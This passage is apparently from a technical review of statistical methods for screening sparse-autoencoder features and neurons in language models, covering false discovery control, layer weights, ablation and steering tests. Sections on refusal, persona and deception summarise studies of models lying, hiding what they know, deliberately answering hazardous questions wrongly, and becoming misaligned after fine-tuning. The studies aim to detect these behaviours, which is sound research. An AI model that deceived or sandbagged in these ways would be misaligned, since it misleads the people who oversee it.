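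BH's guarantee still holds, but it means very little. If only 2 per cent of the features are exactly null and q = 0.05, the limit on the false discovery rate for independent tests, q × m₀/m, is 0.001. A list containing most of the dictionary's features could meet that limit, and its length would depend mainly on how many prompts the researcher used. This may partly explain why Huang and colleagues' list contains 97 per cent of a layer's neurons.

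### Testing against a minimum effect

One solution is to test whether a feature's link to the behaviour is large enough to matter. The researcher chooses the smallest effect of practical interest, e, and counts every feature with a true effect between −e and e as null. *A Proposed Hybrid Effect Size Plus p-Value Criterion* (2021) calls this a "thick" null hypothesis.

Geneticists use a test of this kind called TREAT. *Topconfects*, a program for ranking genes by effect size, gives its p-value as

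p(e) = 1 − F((|x| − e)/s) + 1 − F((|x| + e)/s)

where x is the estimated effect, s is its standard error and F is the cumulative t distribution. If e is zero, this is the ordinary two-sided t-test. For a feature with an estimated d of 0.3 in a screen with 1,000 texts per group, the ordinary p-value is about 2 in 100 billion. Against a minimum of 0.2, it is 0.013.

The next table shows how large a feature's estimated d would have to be for it to count as the only discovery among 16,384 features at q = 0.05, if the estimates are roughly normal.

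| Texts per group | Tested against zero | Tested against a minimum of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Running BH against zero and then dropping features with small estimates is not the same as testing whether effects exceed a minimum size. A feature whose true effect is exactly 0.2 has an even chance of an estimate above 0.2, however large the sample. *edgeR v4*, a paper on widely used genetics software, warns that combining the two cutoffs can lose control of the FDR. *From reads to genes to pathways* gives an example where an ordinary test found more than 5,000 genes that differed between pregnant and lactating groups. It then tests for changes of more than 1.5-fold instead of filtering the list.

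The minimum is partly a matter of judgement. *Topconfects* avoids choosing a single one. It finds the largest minimum at which each gene would still be selected at a given FDR, then ranks the genes by that number. The FDR guarantee applies to a minimum fixed in advance, so choosing one after seeing the lists has the same problem as choosing q afterwards.

Sparse features need a different test, because the TREAT formula relies on the same approximation as the t-test. Shuffling the labels does not help directly, because it simulates no link rather than a small one. If the researcher records only whether a feature fires, an exact test can use the odds ratio, which is the odds of failure when the feature fires divided by the odds when it does not. Suppose 61 of 300 prompts are failures, and a feature fires on 20 prompts, 10 of which are failures. The one-sided p-value is 0.002 under the null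 hypothesis of no link, but 0.07 under the null hypothesis that the odds ratio is 2 or less.

The choice of test also affects which covariates are valid. Label-blind magnitude was valid for a permutation test because every assignment of the labels is equally likely for a null feature, but this no longer holds if null features can have small links. The error is probably small, because a d of 0.2 adds only about 1 per cent to a feature's variance when the groups are equal in size. Weights based on firing rate remain valid with the exact test, because it holds fixed the number of prompts on which the feature fires. Layer weights fixed in advance also remain valid.

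### Testing a feature given the others

Requiring a minimum effect size removes weak overlaps but not strong ones. For example, a feature that fires on "wait" can have a very large d for reasoning. Conditional tests check whether a feature is still linked to the behaviour after allowing for other features. The stepwise search does this, and knockoffs do it for the whole dictionary at once.

A conditional test depends on how accurately the other features measure what they represent. In the simulation by Mencattini and colleagues, one feature equals the outcome exactly, so controlling for it removes every other feature's link to the outcome. If noise made up a fifth of that feature's variance within each group, controlling for it would leave a fifth of each overlap. The overlapping features would then still pass the test with about 25 times as much data.

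Conditional tests also cannot distinguish a behaviour from a cue that always accompanies it. If every reasoning text contains "wait" and no other text does, only new texts can show whether a feature follows the reasoning or the word. A feature of a random network could pass a knockoff test if it carried information about the label that no other feature did, although Enkhbayar presents knockoffs as a way to tell genuine computational features from spurious patterns.

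Researchers can also compare each feature with the typical one, using a null distribution estimated from the data, as Efron proposes in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing*. If most features have small links that give their scores a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, a score of 5 has a p-value of about 0.1 instead of less than 1 in a million. This comparison tests whether a feature's link is stronger than usual for the dictionary, which is often closer to what a researcher wants to know.

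### Why weights cannot repair the null hypothesis

A weight changes how much evidence a feature needs to count as a discovery, but not the hypothesis being tested. If the null hypothesis is "no link", the feature for "keys" is a true discovery whatever its weight.

Weights also have little effect on strong links. With 1,000 texts per group, a feature with a d of 0.9 has a p-value below 10⁻⁸⁰. A weight of 0.01 multiplies that p-value by only 100, so the feature would still pass easily. For weaker links, weighting by layer can favour features in a promising layer, but it cannot separate word detectors from other features in the same layer.

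*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* screened only middle-to-late layers, in effect giving every other layer a weight of zero. It chose these layers partly because features in the middle layers depended less on single tokens, yet most of the selected features still responded to a few inserted words.

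## Measurements of where behaviour-linked features lie

Weights based on layer, position or magnitude can be valid without adding any discoveries. They help only if the features given more weight are more likely than the others to have real links to the behaviour. Two large studies have counted neurons across nearly all the layers of a model, but most work on refusal, deception and personas covers only a few layers.

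### Depth differs between behaviours

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons that work together in Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta. They did not choose any behaviours in advance. Their method has four steps:

1. For each of ten million prompts, score every neuron at the final token by its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the predicted next token. Keep the top five neurons in each layer.
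2. Connect neurons that appear in these lists together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Divide the resulting network into groups of up to 128 neurons.
4. On new prompts, remove a group to see if the prediction changes. Then keep the group and remove nearly all the other neurons in the same layers to see if the prediction survives.

At least one group passed these tests on 10.3 per cent of prompts, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. A language model then sorted the groups into eight classes of behaviour. Shilov and colleagues describe the depth of four of these classes.

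| Class | Layers with the most neurons (numbered from 0) |
|---|---|
| Completing a partly written word | 0, with a second peak at 15–17 |
| Retrieval and computation, including arithmetic | 17–22 |
| Grammar | 18 onwards |
| Suppressing or promoting one particular token | The last layers |

The search used no behaviour labels, so this evidence is not circular. It also kept five neurons per layer, so layers with large scores could not dominate the set of candidates.

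However, a behaviour's class can be a poor guide to where its neurons lie. One group of six neurons, all between layers 2 and 14, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. A researcher who favoured layers from 18 onwards because this behaviour is grammatical would have given all six a low weight. The study is also weak evidence about deception or refusal, because it covers only one model and behaviours that affect a single next token.

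### Language neurons are mostly in late layers

Shilov and colleagues left out the last two layers because their scores were noisier there. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) searched the same model for neurons that behave differently in one of seven languages, and 22 per cent of those it found were in these two layers. It compared each neuron's distribution of activations in every pair of languages and selected the neurons whose distributions overlapped least.

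The study describes a U-shaped pattern, with language neurons in both early and late layers. Its counts are much more lopsided than that.

| Layers | Llama-3.1-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| First six | 5% | 13% |
| Middle | 22% | 21% |
| Last six | 73% | 66% |

The method used to identify language neurons affects how many are found in each layer. An older method, based on how often a neuron's activation is positive in each language, puts 58 per cent of Llama's language neurons in the last six layers.

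This profile comes from the same kind of search that the weights would assist. That is acceptable for a researcher screening for an eighth language on new prompts, because the weights only need to predict where a similar search will find something. The profile is weaker evidence of where the model uses language, since a statistic that favours late layers would favour them in both searches. In the study's partial check, replacing the selected neurons' activations with their averages in other languages made the model much worse at the target language. Shifting random neurons in the same layers by an equivalent amount had about 1 per cent of the effect, so being in a late layer does not by itself make a neuron important.

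Even a very strong depth pattern adds only a modest number of discoveries when features are weighted by layer. In Llama, single-language neurons are about 12 times as common in the last six layers as elsewhere, which would justify giving those layers a large weight. In the earlier example with 36 layers, a feature had a 50 per cent chance of being found if it was the only discovery. Giving six layers ten times the weight of the others raises that chance to 60 per cent in those six and lowers it to 43 per cent elsewhere. If 73 per cent of linked features are in the favoured layers, the search finds about 56 per cent of all linked features instead of 50. If the new behaviour has no linked features in those layers, the search finds 43 per cent.

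### Features that respond to input and features that shape output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured what features do at each depth without choosing a behaviour. They took 100 random SAE features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each feature, they found the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most when projected directly onto the model's vocabulary, a technique called the logit lens. They then computed two scores:

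- The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20.
- The output score measures how much the probability and rank of the best of the 20 tokens rise when the researchers greatly amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. A researcher might therefore favour early layers when screening for features linked to a property of the prompt, such as its topic, and late layers for a property of the answer.

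The pattern may partly reflect how well the tokens or descriptions capture each feature. *From Input to Output* (2026) scored descriptions of 250 features at five depths. The average output score was 23 per cent at layer 0 and 47 per cent at layer 24. After an automated agent refined the descriptions, the averages were 66 to 72 per cent at all five depths. The two studies define their output scores differently, but the second suggests that many early features have effects that a good description can capture.

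Neither study shows where features linked to a given behaviour are. Favouring late layers might at most reduce the number of word detectors on the list, such as the feature for "keys" in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's screen.

The output score could be a covariate. Computing it takes only one run of the model per feature on a neutral prompt, so it does not use the behaviour labels. It also separates features within a layer, and Arad and colleagues found that even among features in later layers, those with high output scores were better at steering the model. About 60 per cent of all features scored below 0.01, so dropping them would multiply the weight of the rest by 2.5. Dropping them makes sense for a researcher who wants features to steer with, but nobody seems to have tested whether a high output score predicts a link to a behaviour.

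### Refusal and personas: mostly middle layers

Several studies of refusal chose middle layers. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used layer 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. In the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, they used layer 16 to induce refusal and layer 12 to remove it. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used layer 18 of 28 in one Qwen3 model and layer 19 of 36 in another.

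These studies looked for the layer that best controls refusal, which may not be the layer with the most refusal-linked features. Joad and colleagues warn that the choice of layers for feature analysis depends on which SAEs are publicly available, which may bias the results towards later layers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* used an SAE after block 27 and found refusal features there too, including one that promotes the word "As" at the start of a refusal. A study of a single layer can show that it has linked features, but not that it has more than other layers.

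The evidence on personas has a similar problem. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful advice, which made them behave badly on unrelated questions too. They then looked for features whose average activation differed between these models and models fine-tuned on good advice. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation were clearest at the middle layers they analysed, while features for prompt structure dominated the early layers and features for output structure dominated the later ones. All the features that induced bad behaviour when steered were also in the middle layers, but the team steered mainly at those layers, so the steering result is partly circular.

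Some studies assume which depth is best without testing it. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) screened only one layer, at 63 per cent depth, because work on two other models had found the best layers between 60 and 70 per cent. Its results are not further evidence for that range, because it compared no other layers.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) followed the direction for an "evil" persona through every layer. The direction changed sharply at one attention layer (layer 20 in a Qwen model, layer 14 in a Llama model) and then stayed nearly constant. If a persona direction persists from the layer where it forms to the end of the network, a screen could find linked features at every later layer, many of them near-copies of each other. Layer weights would then have to favour about half of the layers, which would add little statistical power.

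Most of these studies used layers between a third and two thirds of the way through the network. For a new behaviour of this kind, these results might justify giving the middle third three times the weight of the rest. In the 36-layer example, this raises a feature's chance of being a lone discovery from 50 to 54 per cent in the middle and lowers it to 46 per cent elsewhere. If two thirds of the linked features are in the middle, the search finds about 52 per cent of them overall. The weights therefore make little difference, whether or not the guess about the middle layers is right.

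### Deception: the better depth depends on the lie

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained classifiers to detect lies from activations at two depths in Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. They tested the classifiers on four types of lie that differed from the training data. The table gives the AUC of an ordinary linear classifier.

| Type of lie | 20% depth | 66% depth |
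|---|---|---|
| Lying about itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Hiding that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Giving wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying that it knows how to do a hazardous task | 0.14 | 0.13 |

By this measure, the deeper layer is better for the first two types and worse for the third. But an AUC well below 0.5 also indicates a link, with honest answers scoring as more deceptive than lies. In a two-sided screen, 0.31 would be stronger evidence than 0.64 because it is further from 0.5, so the deeper layer would be better for the third type and worse for the second. Layer weights for deception would therefore depend on the type of lie and the test.

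Depth mattered much less when Moustafa and colleagues trained and tested a classifier on the same type of lie, using a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. The AUC was 1.00 at both depths for the first two types. It rose from 0.75 to 0.82 for the third and from 0.94 to 0.95 for the fourth. A feature screen also looks for links within one set of prompts, so this result may be more relevant to screening, and it gives little reason to favour either depth.

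Other measurements show similarly broad patterns across layers. In Lee's study of contradictions, a classifier for coherent statements had a balanced accuracy of 0.79 at its best layer (18 of 34) and 0.76 at the last. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) found the signal for lying mostly in layers 15 to 30, but suggests that the model forms the lie in layers 10 to 15 and then refines it. If so, weights based on the strongest signal would favour the layers that refine the lie over those that form it. Confirming this pattern would take many more prompts, according to the paper.

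### Position and what pooling hides

Most of these studies chose one position in advance, so they cannot show which position is best. Joad and colleagues read SAE features at the token just before the model's reply, which is part of the chat template, not the user's request. They describe this as the model's decision state, and features found there may reflect the decision to refuse. They also point out that reading only this token misses features that respond to a harmful request earlier in the prompt. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* looked only at tokens in the refusal itself, so some of its features may reflect the wording of an apology rather than the decision to refuse.

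Some evidence suggests that template tokens matter. *Can LLMs Lie?* found that in layers 10 to 15, tokens without content collect key information for a lie from earlier tokens. The best position can also change with the layer and the intervention. In Llama 3 8B, Joad and colleagues used the token that ends the user's turn to remove refusal and a later template token to induce it. Shilov and colleagues used only the final token, and expect that they missed groups of neurons that work across positions. In a sum such as "2+5=", for example, some neurons may process the numbers at positions before the final token.

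Averaging over tokens can hide a link at one position. Suppose a feature's activations vary independently across 50 tokens, with a standard deviation of s, and the behaviour raises the activation by s at one token only. At that token, the groups differ by one standard deviation. Averaging over all 50 tokens reduces the difference to s/50 and the standard deviation to s/√50, so the standardised difference falls to 1/√50, or about 0.14. Detecting it then takes about 50 times as many prompts. If the behaviour instead raises the activation at every token, averaging makes the link easier to detect, though by less than a factor of √50 when tokens are correlated. Vetter and colleagues averaged over all tokens except the system prompt, which suits a persona that lasts throughout a text better than a feature that fires once.

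Testing features at a second position only slightly reduces the chance of a discovery at the first. Suppose a researcher tests every feature both at the last template token and as an average over the reply, and gives the first test three times the weight of the second. The chance of a lone discovery at the template token is then 48 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when only that token is tested. A feature with an equally strong link in the reply has a 40 per cent chance of being discovered, and the researcher might have missed it altogether by testing only the template token. The evidence for including both positions is clearer than the evidence for any particular weights.

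### Magnitude, firing rate and rare features

None of these studies measured whether label-blind magnitude predicts a link to a behaviour, but some give reasons to doubt it. In Lee's data, the main direction of variation at layer 12 accounted for 92 per cent of the variance and was almost perfectly correlated with the length of the activation vector. When Lee rescaled all the vectors to the same length, the share fell to 26 per cent. Some of the SAE features that fired on nearly every prompt also had correlations with that length, positive or negative, of up to 0.91 in absolute value. Favouring large activations could therefore favour features that track the overall scale of the residual stream, and these would be linked to the behaviour only if the scale is.

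Raw magnitudes are also hard to compare. To make models refuse, Joad and colleagues added a direction of length 100 in Gemma 2 9B but only 2.5 in Llama 3 8B, so a cutoff from one model would be of little use in the other. Firing rates differ between layers too. In the language-neuron study, the share of positive activations in Llama ranged from 16 per cent at layer 17 to 48 per cent at the last layer, so a weight based on the raw rate would partly favour the last layer. Ranking neurons or features within their own layer would avoid this.

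The language-neuron study also tested selecting neurons by measures that grow with the size of a difference in activation. These measures favoured neurons with high variance. When the same number of neurons was selected, replacing their activations caused damage that was less specific to the target language. Between 63 and 72 per cent of the English neurons had negative average activations on English text, so a search for frequent positive activations would have missed most of them. SAE features cannot be negative, so this last problem does not apply to them.

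Evidence that behaviour-linked features fire often can be circular, because some selection methods favour features that fire often. Joad and colleagues ranked features by the share of refused prompts on which they fire minus the same share for answered prompts. A feature that fires on 9 per cent of refused prompts can score at most 0.09, so rare features can hardly ever reach the top ten. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* chose its refusal features by how often and how strongly they fire, which also favours frequent features. Lee's rare candidate feature for paradox would have ranked low by either method.

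A large difference between groups may be a poor guide to what a feature does. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between the size of a feature's shift and how well it steered the model. Their candidates all came from the 200 largest shifts in each direction for each type of harmful advice, so this result does not show that features with smaller shifts would steer the model equally well.

The best-supported use of firing rate is to remove features that never fire. In Vetter and colleagues' four models, only 7 to 27 per cent of features had a non-zero shift on the 44 test prompts. The rest almost certainly never fired, since two averages of non-zero activations would rarely be identical. Dropping them would multiply the threshold for the remaining features by about 4 to 14. In the 36-layer example, this would raise the chance of a lone discovery from 50 per cent to between 60 and 70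 per cent, without losing any feature that could have passed. The language-neuron profile adds no more than this, even in the layers it upweights. The gain would be smaller with more varied prompts, because more features would fire at least once.

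## Intervention experiments on the selected features

In recent experiments, the strength of a feature's association with a behaviour poorly predicted the effects of ablating the feature or steering with it.

### Altering features that BH selected

Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks include naming a country's capital or language, giving antonyms, doing simple arithmetic, and completing sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's screen. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer, in units of its standard deviation within each task.

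They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. A filter on firing rate, which ignored the outcome, left between 329 and 679 features per model. They then fitted a linear model to predict the outcome from these features' average activations, and tested each feature's importance while allowing for correlations between features. BH at q = 0.05 within each task selected 799 combinations of feature and task. Of these, 756 had enough evaluation prompts to measure an effect.

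They estimated the effects with gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each number in the residual stream changes, and one backward pass through the model gives it at every token. If a feature has direction d and activation zₜ at token t, and the gradient there is gₜ, then

effect of ablating the feature ≈ −Σₜ zₜ (d · gₜ)

The same pass provides this estimate for every feature. For 208 of the 756 combinations (28 per cent), the average estimate was within 0.001 standard deviations of zero. More than a quarter of the features BH selected would therefore barely affect the answer if ablated one at a time.

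The test results also did not show which selected features had the largest effects. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues steered with each selected feature by an amount equal to its largest activation. The feature with the strongest test result had the largest effect per unit of steering in three of the 28 combinations, about as many as expected by chance. The gradient estimate, computed on the same prompts as the steering effects, identified the feature with the largest effect per unit of steering in 16.

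In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first for this task raised the probability to 0.353, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example by a rule that favoured gradients, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

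### Why natural prompts do not determine an effect

Suppose two features, A and B, always have the same activation on natural prompts, and the output equals B's activation. Both features predict the output perfectly on these prompts, but only ablating B changes it. The data from these prompts would be the same if the output equalled A's activation, or three times A's minus twice B's. More prompts of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, because A and B never differ on them.

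Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Natural prompts give the output only for the combinations of activations they produce, and an intervention can create a combination that no natural prompt produces. For any such intervention, one could change the model's response without changing its output on any natural prompt, so the same data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The result applies to correlations, t-tests, rank tests and any other score that uses only natural activations and outputs.

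In their data, more than 99.9 per cent of a typical steering change lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. This is partly because they compared prompts only within groups of at most eleven that shared a task, an answer and a length. Eleven points can vary in at most ten directions, while the activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. With far more prompts per group, less of the change would lie outside the observed directions, but it would still be impossible to separate features that always fire together.

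### How much a linear probe overstates the effect

Association scores such as t-statistics do not predict the size of an effect, so Guo and colleagues used a linear probe for comparison. The probe regresses the output on how far the activations at the final token point along a feature's direction. Its slope is a prediction of how much the output will change when a researcher steers by one unit. They show that the error in this prediction has exactly three parts:

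- The slope of the regression across prompts can differ from the output's slope at each individual prompt.
- Other activations that rise and fall with the feature can affect the output, as B does in the example above.
- Ablation removes more on prompts where the feature fires strongly, and the model may be unusually sensitive on those prompts. Steering by a fixed amount avoids this error.

For the features BH selected, the median estimated effect of steering was only 2.8 to 4.6 per cent of the probe's prediction, depending on the model. Sampling error cannot explain a median this low, because in simulations where it was the only source of disagreement, the median was between 7 and 23 per cent.

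Guo and colleagues steered with features that had large probe slopes. When the steps were very small, the gradient estimate was closer to the measured effect than the probe was in all 380 cases. Gradients are less reliable for large steps. At a step equal to a feature's largest activation, the measured effect differed from the gradient estimate by more than half for 4 to 24 per cent of the BH-selected features. At five times that step, the share was 65 to 74 per cent.

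Gradients can also misestimate the effect of ablation. In one of Guo and colleagues' worked examples, a feature's activation is 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the output is a quarter of the square of the activation. The gradient estimate averages −1. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts, so the true average change is −0.5, as the regression predicts.

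In the language models, however, gradients did much better than probes. When Guo and colleagues ablated the selected features one at a time, the gradient estimate had the correct sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases with a non-zero effect, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probe. The probe scored below 50 per cent because it predicts no change whenever a feature is inactive at the final token, and those predictions counted as wrong.

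Of the 548 combinations with an estimated effect above 0.001 standard deviations, 213 had a feature that never fired at the final token. A screen that reads only the final token would miss these 213, and position weights that strongly favour that token would make them harder to find. Probes that average over all tokens avoid most of this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign from the gradient estimate in 16 to 54 per cent of cases.

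### Choosing features by their estimated effect

Guo and colleagues also compared six rules for choosing up to ten features per task. They ablated each chosen set on held-out prompts and measured the size of the average change in the outcome. The table shows these sizes averaged over 28 combinations of model and task, calculated from the published differences.

| Rule for choosing features | Average effect, in standard deviations |
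|---|---|
| Gradient estimate | 1.07 |
| Importance test with BH | 0.58 |
| Difference in mean activation | 0.35 |
| Rank test | 0.14 |
| Correlation | 0.12 |
| Slope of the probe | 0.01 |

The features that scored highest on a rank test had about an eighth of the effect of those selected using gradients. This matters because many published screens use rank tests or similar scores.

The importance test with BH did much better than the simpler rules. It did worse than the gradient rule overall, though this could be due to the choice of tasks. It beat the gradient rule on Gemma 2 2B, and most of the gradient rule's advantage came from Gemma 2 9B. The comparison also favours the gradient rule by design, because that rule is meant to find the set with the largest estimated ablation effect.

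### Why the controls need to fire as often

Ablating a feature that fires often and strongly will disturb a model, whatever the feature represents. A fair test therefore compares the feature with others that are equally active. Randomly chosen features are usually too weak a comparison, because most features in a dictionary fire rarely, and ablating a feature does nothing when it isn't firing.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used matched controls at two layers in each of two small Pythia models. For each SAE feature, the study found the next token that was most over-represented when the feature fired. It then selected the 150 features per layer with the strongest over-representation and ablated each one on separate text. A feature passed if ablating it harmed the prediction of its token more than other predictions, by at least 1.96 standard errors.

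The study matched each selected feature with three control features from the same layer that had similar firing rates and average activations but different associated tokens. It tested the controls on the selected feature's token. Of the 405 selected features with enough data and a suitable control, 45 per cent passed, compared with 0.5 per cent of the controls. Strong enrichment is therefore evidence of a specific effect, although more than half of the strongly enriched features did not show one.

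The figure for the controls counts a pass only when at least two of the three controls pass, which is harder than passing a single test. With one control per feature, 2 per cent passed, close to the 2.5 per cent expected by chance. Chance would produce at most about ten of the 183 passes among the selected features, so the lack of correction for multiple testing matters little here.

An earlier run matched controls on firing rate but not on average activation, and 7 per cent of the controls passed. Closer matching may explain some of the later drop. But the later run also used different methods to choose each feature's token, ablate features and calculate standard errors, so the effect of the matching alone is unknown.

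The other 195 selected features had no result, mostly because their token was too rare in the text set aside for ablation. The token for 118 of them was "send", as in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in one article and never in the ablation text. This resembles "the keys" in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's prompts, because a single article can produce many strongly associated features. Counting every feature that lacked enough data as a failure would lower the pass rate from 45 to 31 per cent.

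### When ablation and steering disagree

A feature that fails an ablation test may still have an effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* checked its test on directions, calculated from gradients, that should strongly affect each token. The test detected 90 per cent of them in the smaller model. In one layer of the larger model, ablating these directions nearly always harmed other predictions more than the intended one, so failures there are hard to interpret. In the smaller model alone, 40 per cent of the selected features passed and none of the controls did.

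The study also added each feature where it was normally inactive. This helped the model predict the associated token for 65 per cent of the features, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. The experiment had no matched controls, so some of these effects may not be specific to the features.

Such differences arise partly because steering uses only a feature's direction, while the effect of ablation also depends on when the feature fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) argues that evaluations often confuse these two properties. If a feature's direction matches a concept but the feature does not fire when the concept is present, it could still be useful for steering even though ablating it has no effect.

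Results also differ between behaviours. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that partly suppressing SAE features gave more precise control over concepts than intervening on the original model's units. Their method removed concepts effectively with little damage to the model's other predictions. A small steering experiment in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* barely changed benchmark results, which fits the paper's finding that many of the selected features respond to particular words.

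### Building e-values from ablations

Ablation tests raise the same multiple-testing problem as association tests. Enkhbayar notes that measuring the effects of thousands of features does not by itself limit the share of false discoveries. A researcher running ablations can also keep adding prompts and stop when the result looks convincing, but ordinary p-values and confidence intervals are not valid when the stopping point depends on the results.

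*Certified Interventional Fidelity* solves the stopping problem with intervals that are valid at every sample size at once. To test whether an average effect equals m, it treats each new result as a bet. Let Bₜ be the result on prompt t, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let λₜ be a stake chosen before seeing that result. After n prompts, the evidence against m is

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(B₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Bₙ − m))

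If the true average is m, each factor has an expected value of one, so the product is an e-value no matter when the researcher stops. A 95 per cent interval contains every m for which the product has stayed below 20.

The method can need few runs. One experiment restored the normal activations of 13 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in GPT-2 small while the model processed altered prompts. It took 102 samples to show that this recovered at least 90 per cent of the normal behaviour, compared with 1,875 for a simpler method that ignores how much the results vary. These figures are for one group of heads chosen in advance. For scans of many components, the paper names e-value methods as the next step.

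Khera took that step for SAE features in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*. Khera compared the model's behaviour on each prompt with and without a feature, turned these paired results into an e-value, and applied e-BH, which limits the FDR however the e-values depend on one another. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, the method selected six of 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small at a target FDR of 0.05. Five of the six had published descriptions that fitted the task. In a synthetic task where the features with real effects were known, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs and found features with larger effects more often.

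Knockoffs based on a normal distribution selected none of the 89, but this is a weak comparison. At a target of 0.05, knockoffs in their usual form select either no features or at least 20, and they do not test the effect of ablation.

The betting formula shows why ablations can produce large e-values. Suppose a researcher tests whether ablating a feature lowers an output score more often than it raises it. Let B be 1 if the score falls, 0 if it rises and 0.5 if it doesn't change, with m = 0.5 and a stake of 1. Each fall then multiplies the e-value by 1.5, and each rise halves it. A feature that is the only discovery among 89 candidates needs an e-value of 1,780, which takes 19 falls in a row. If it is the only discovery among 16,384 features, it needs about 328,000, which takes only 32 falls in a row.

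This would avoid the huge number of shuffles a permutation test needs and BH's assumptions about dependence. The prompts must still be independent, because a templated set like the one with "the keys" could produce enormous e-values by chance. Prompts that do not activate the feature add no evidence, so rare features need a larger sample.

### The cost of screening for effects directly

A researcher could skip the association test and screen every feature for its effect. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) does something similar for features that respond to only one vocabulary item. It analyses 3.9 million features in six models and tests, with BH correction, whether ablating the single-token features lowers the model's output scores. The single-token features are mostly in early layers.

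Ablating 16,384 features one at a time on 300 prompts would take 4.9 million runs of the model. Most of these runs are unnecessary because the feature is inactive on the prompt. The SAE that Guo and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B has about 41 active features per token, so a 50-token prompt has at most about 2,050 active features, and 300 such prompts would need at most about 615,000 runs. Estimating the effects with gradients takes only 300 forward and backward passes, however many features there are.

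Combining gradients with ablation would take much less compute than ablating every feature. Gradients could pick 100 candidates on one set of prompts, and ablating these on 300 new prompts would take at most 30,000 runs. The final test stays valid because its prompts were not used to pick the candidates.

The screen would also need a minimum effect size, because ablating an active feature nearly always changes the output slightly. With the betting formula, the researcher can set m to the smallest average effect that matters and bet only on larger effects. To show that a feature is specific to deception, for example, the researcher could test the difference between its effects on deceptive responses and on other responses.

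### Gradient estimates as weights

Researchers could instead keep the association test and give more weight to features with large gradient estimates. This can invalidate false discovery control even if they set the weights without looking at the behaviour labels.

Suppose the target behaviour is failure on a task, and the researcher uses gradients of the log-probability of the correct answer. If the model gives that answer probability p, the gradient with respect to the answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is 1 − p, which is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.7 when p is 0.3. The gradient estimate therefore comes mostly from prompts on which the model fails or nearly fails, and it behaves much like the feature's average activation on failures. As shown earlier, weights based on that average are invalid.

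Calculating the gradient weights on separate prompts avoids this. If no other prompts are available, the researcher could multiply the feature's average activation by the average gradient along its direction, both taken over all prompts. Shuffling a null feature's activations among the prompts would leave this product almost unchanged, so it should be nearly safe to use as a weight with a permutation test. But the product doesn't capture any tendency for a feature to fire where the model is most sensitive to it. In Guo and colleagues' ablations, this missing part was larger than the product for 17 to 52 per cent of combinations.

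Gradient weights may not add many discoveries. Among the features BH selected, the typical rank correlation between the strength of the test result and the steering effect was between 0.03 and 0.20. If the correlation is as weak across the whole dictionary, a large gradient estimate is a poor predictor of a small p-value. The weights would then mainly favour features that are useful for interventions, which may still be what the researcher wants.

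Researchers can also use gradients to choose which interventions to run. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* allows promising interventions to be sampled more often, and weights each result according to its probability of being sampled so that the average stays unbiased. Favouring some interventions does not always save time. In one test on an image model, favouring units with large outgoing connections raised the number of samples needed from 64 to 131.

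### Redundant features

Screening features by their individual effects can miss some that contribute to the behaviour. Suppose two features fire together, each at an activation of 1, and the strength of a refusal is their sum, up to a maximum of 1. Ablating either feature alone leaves the refusal at full strength because the other is enough, but ablating both removes it. The gradient is also zero, since a small change to either feature has no effect. A screen of single ablations would therefore miss both features, even though an association test could select them.

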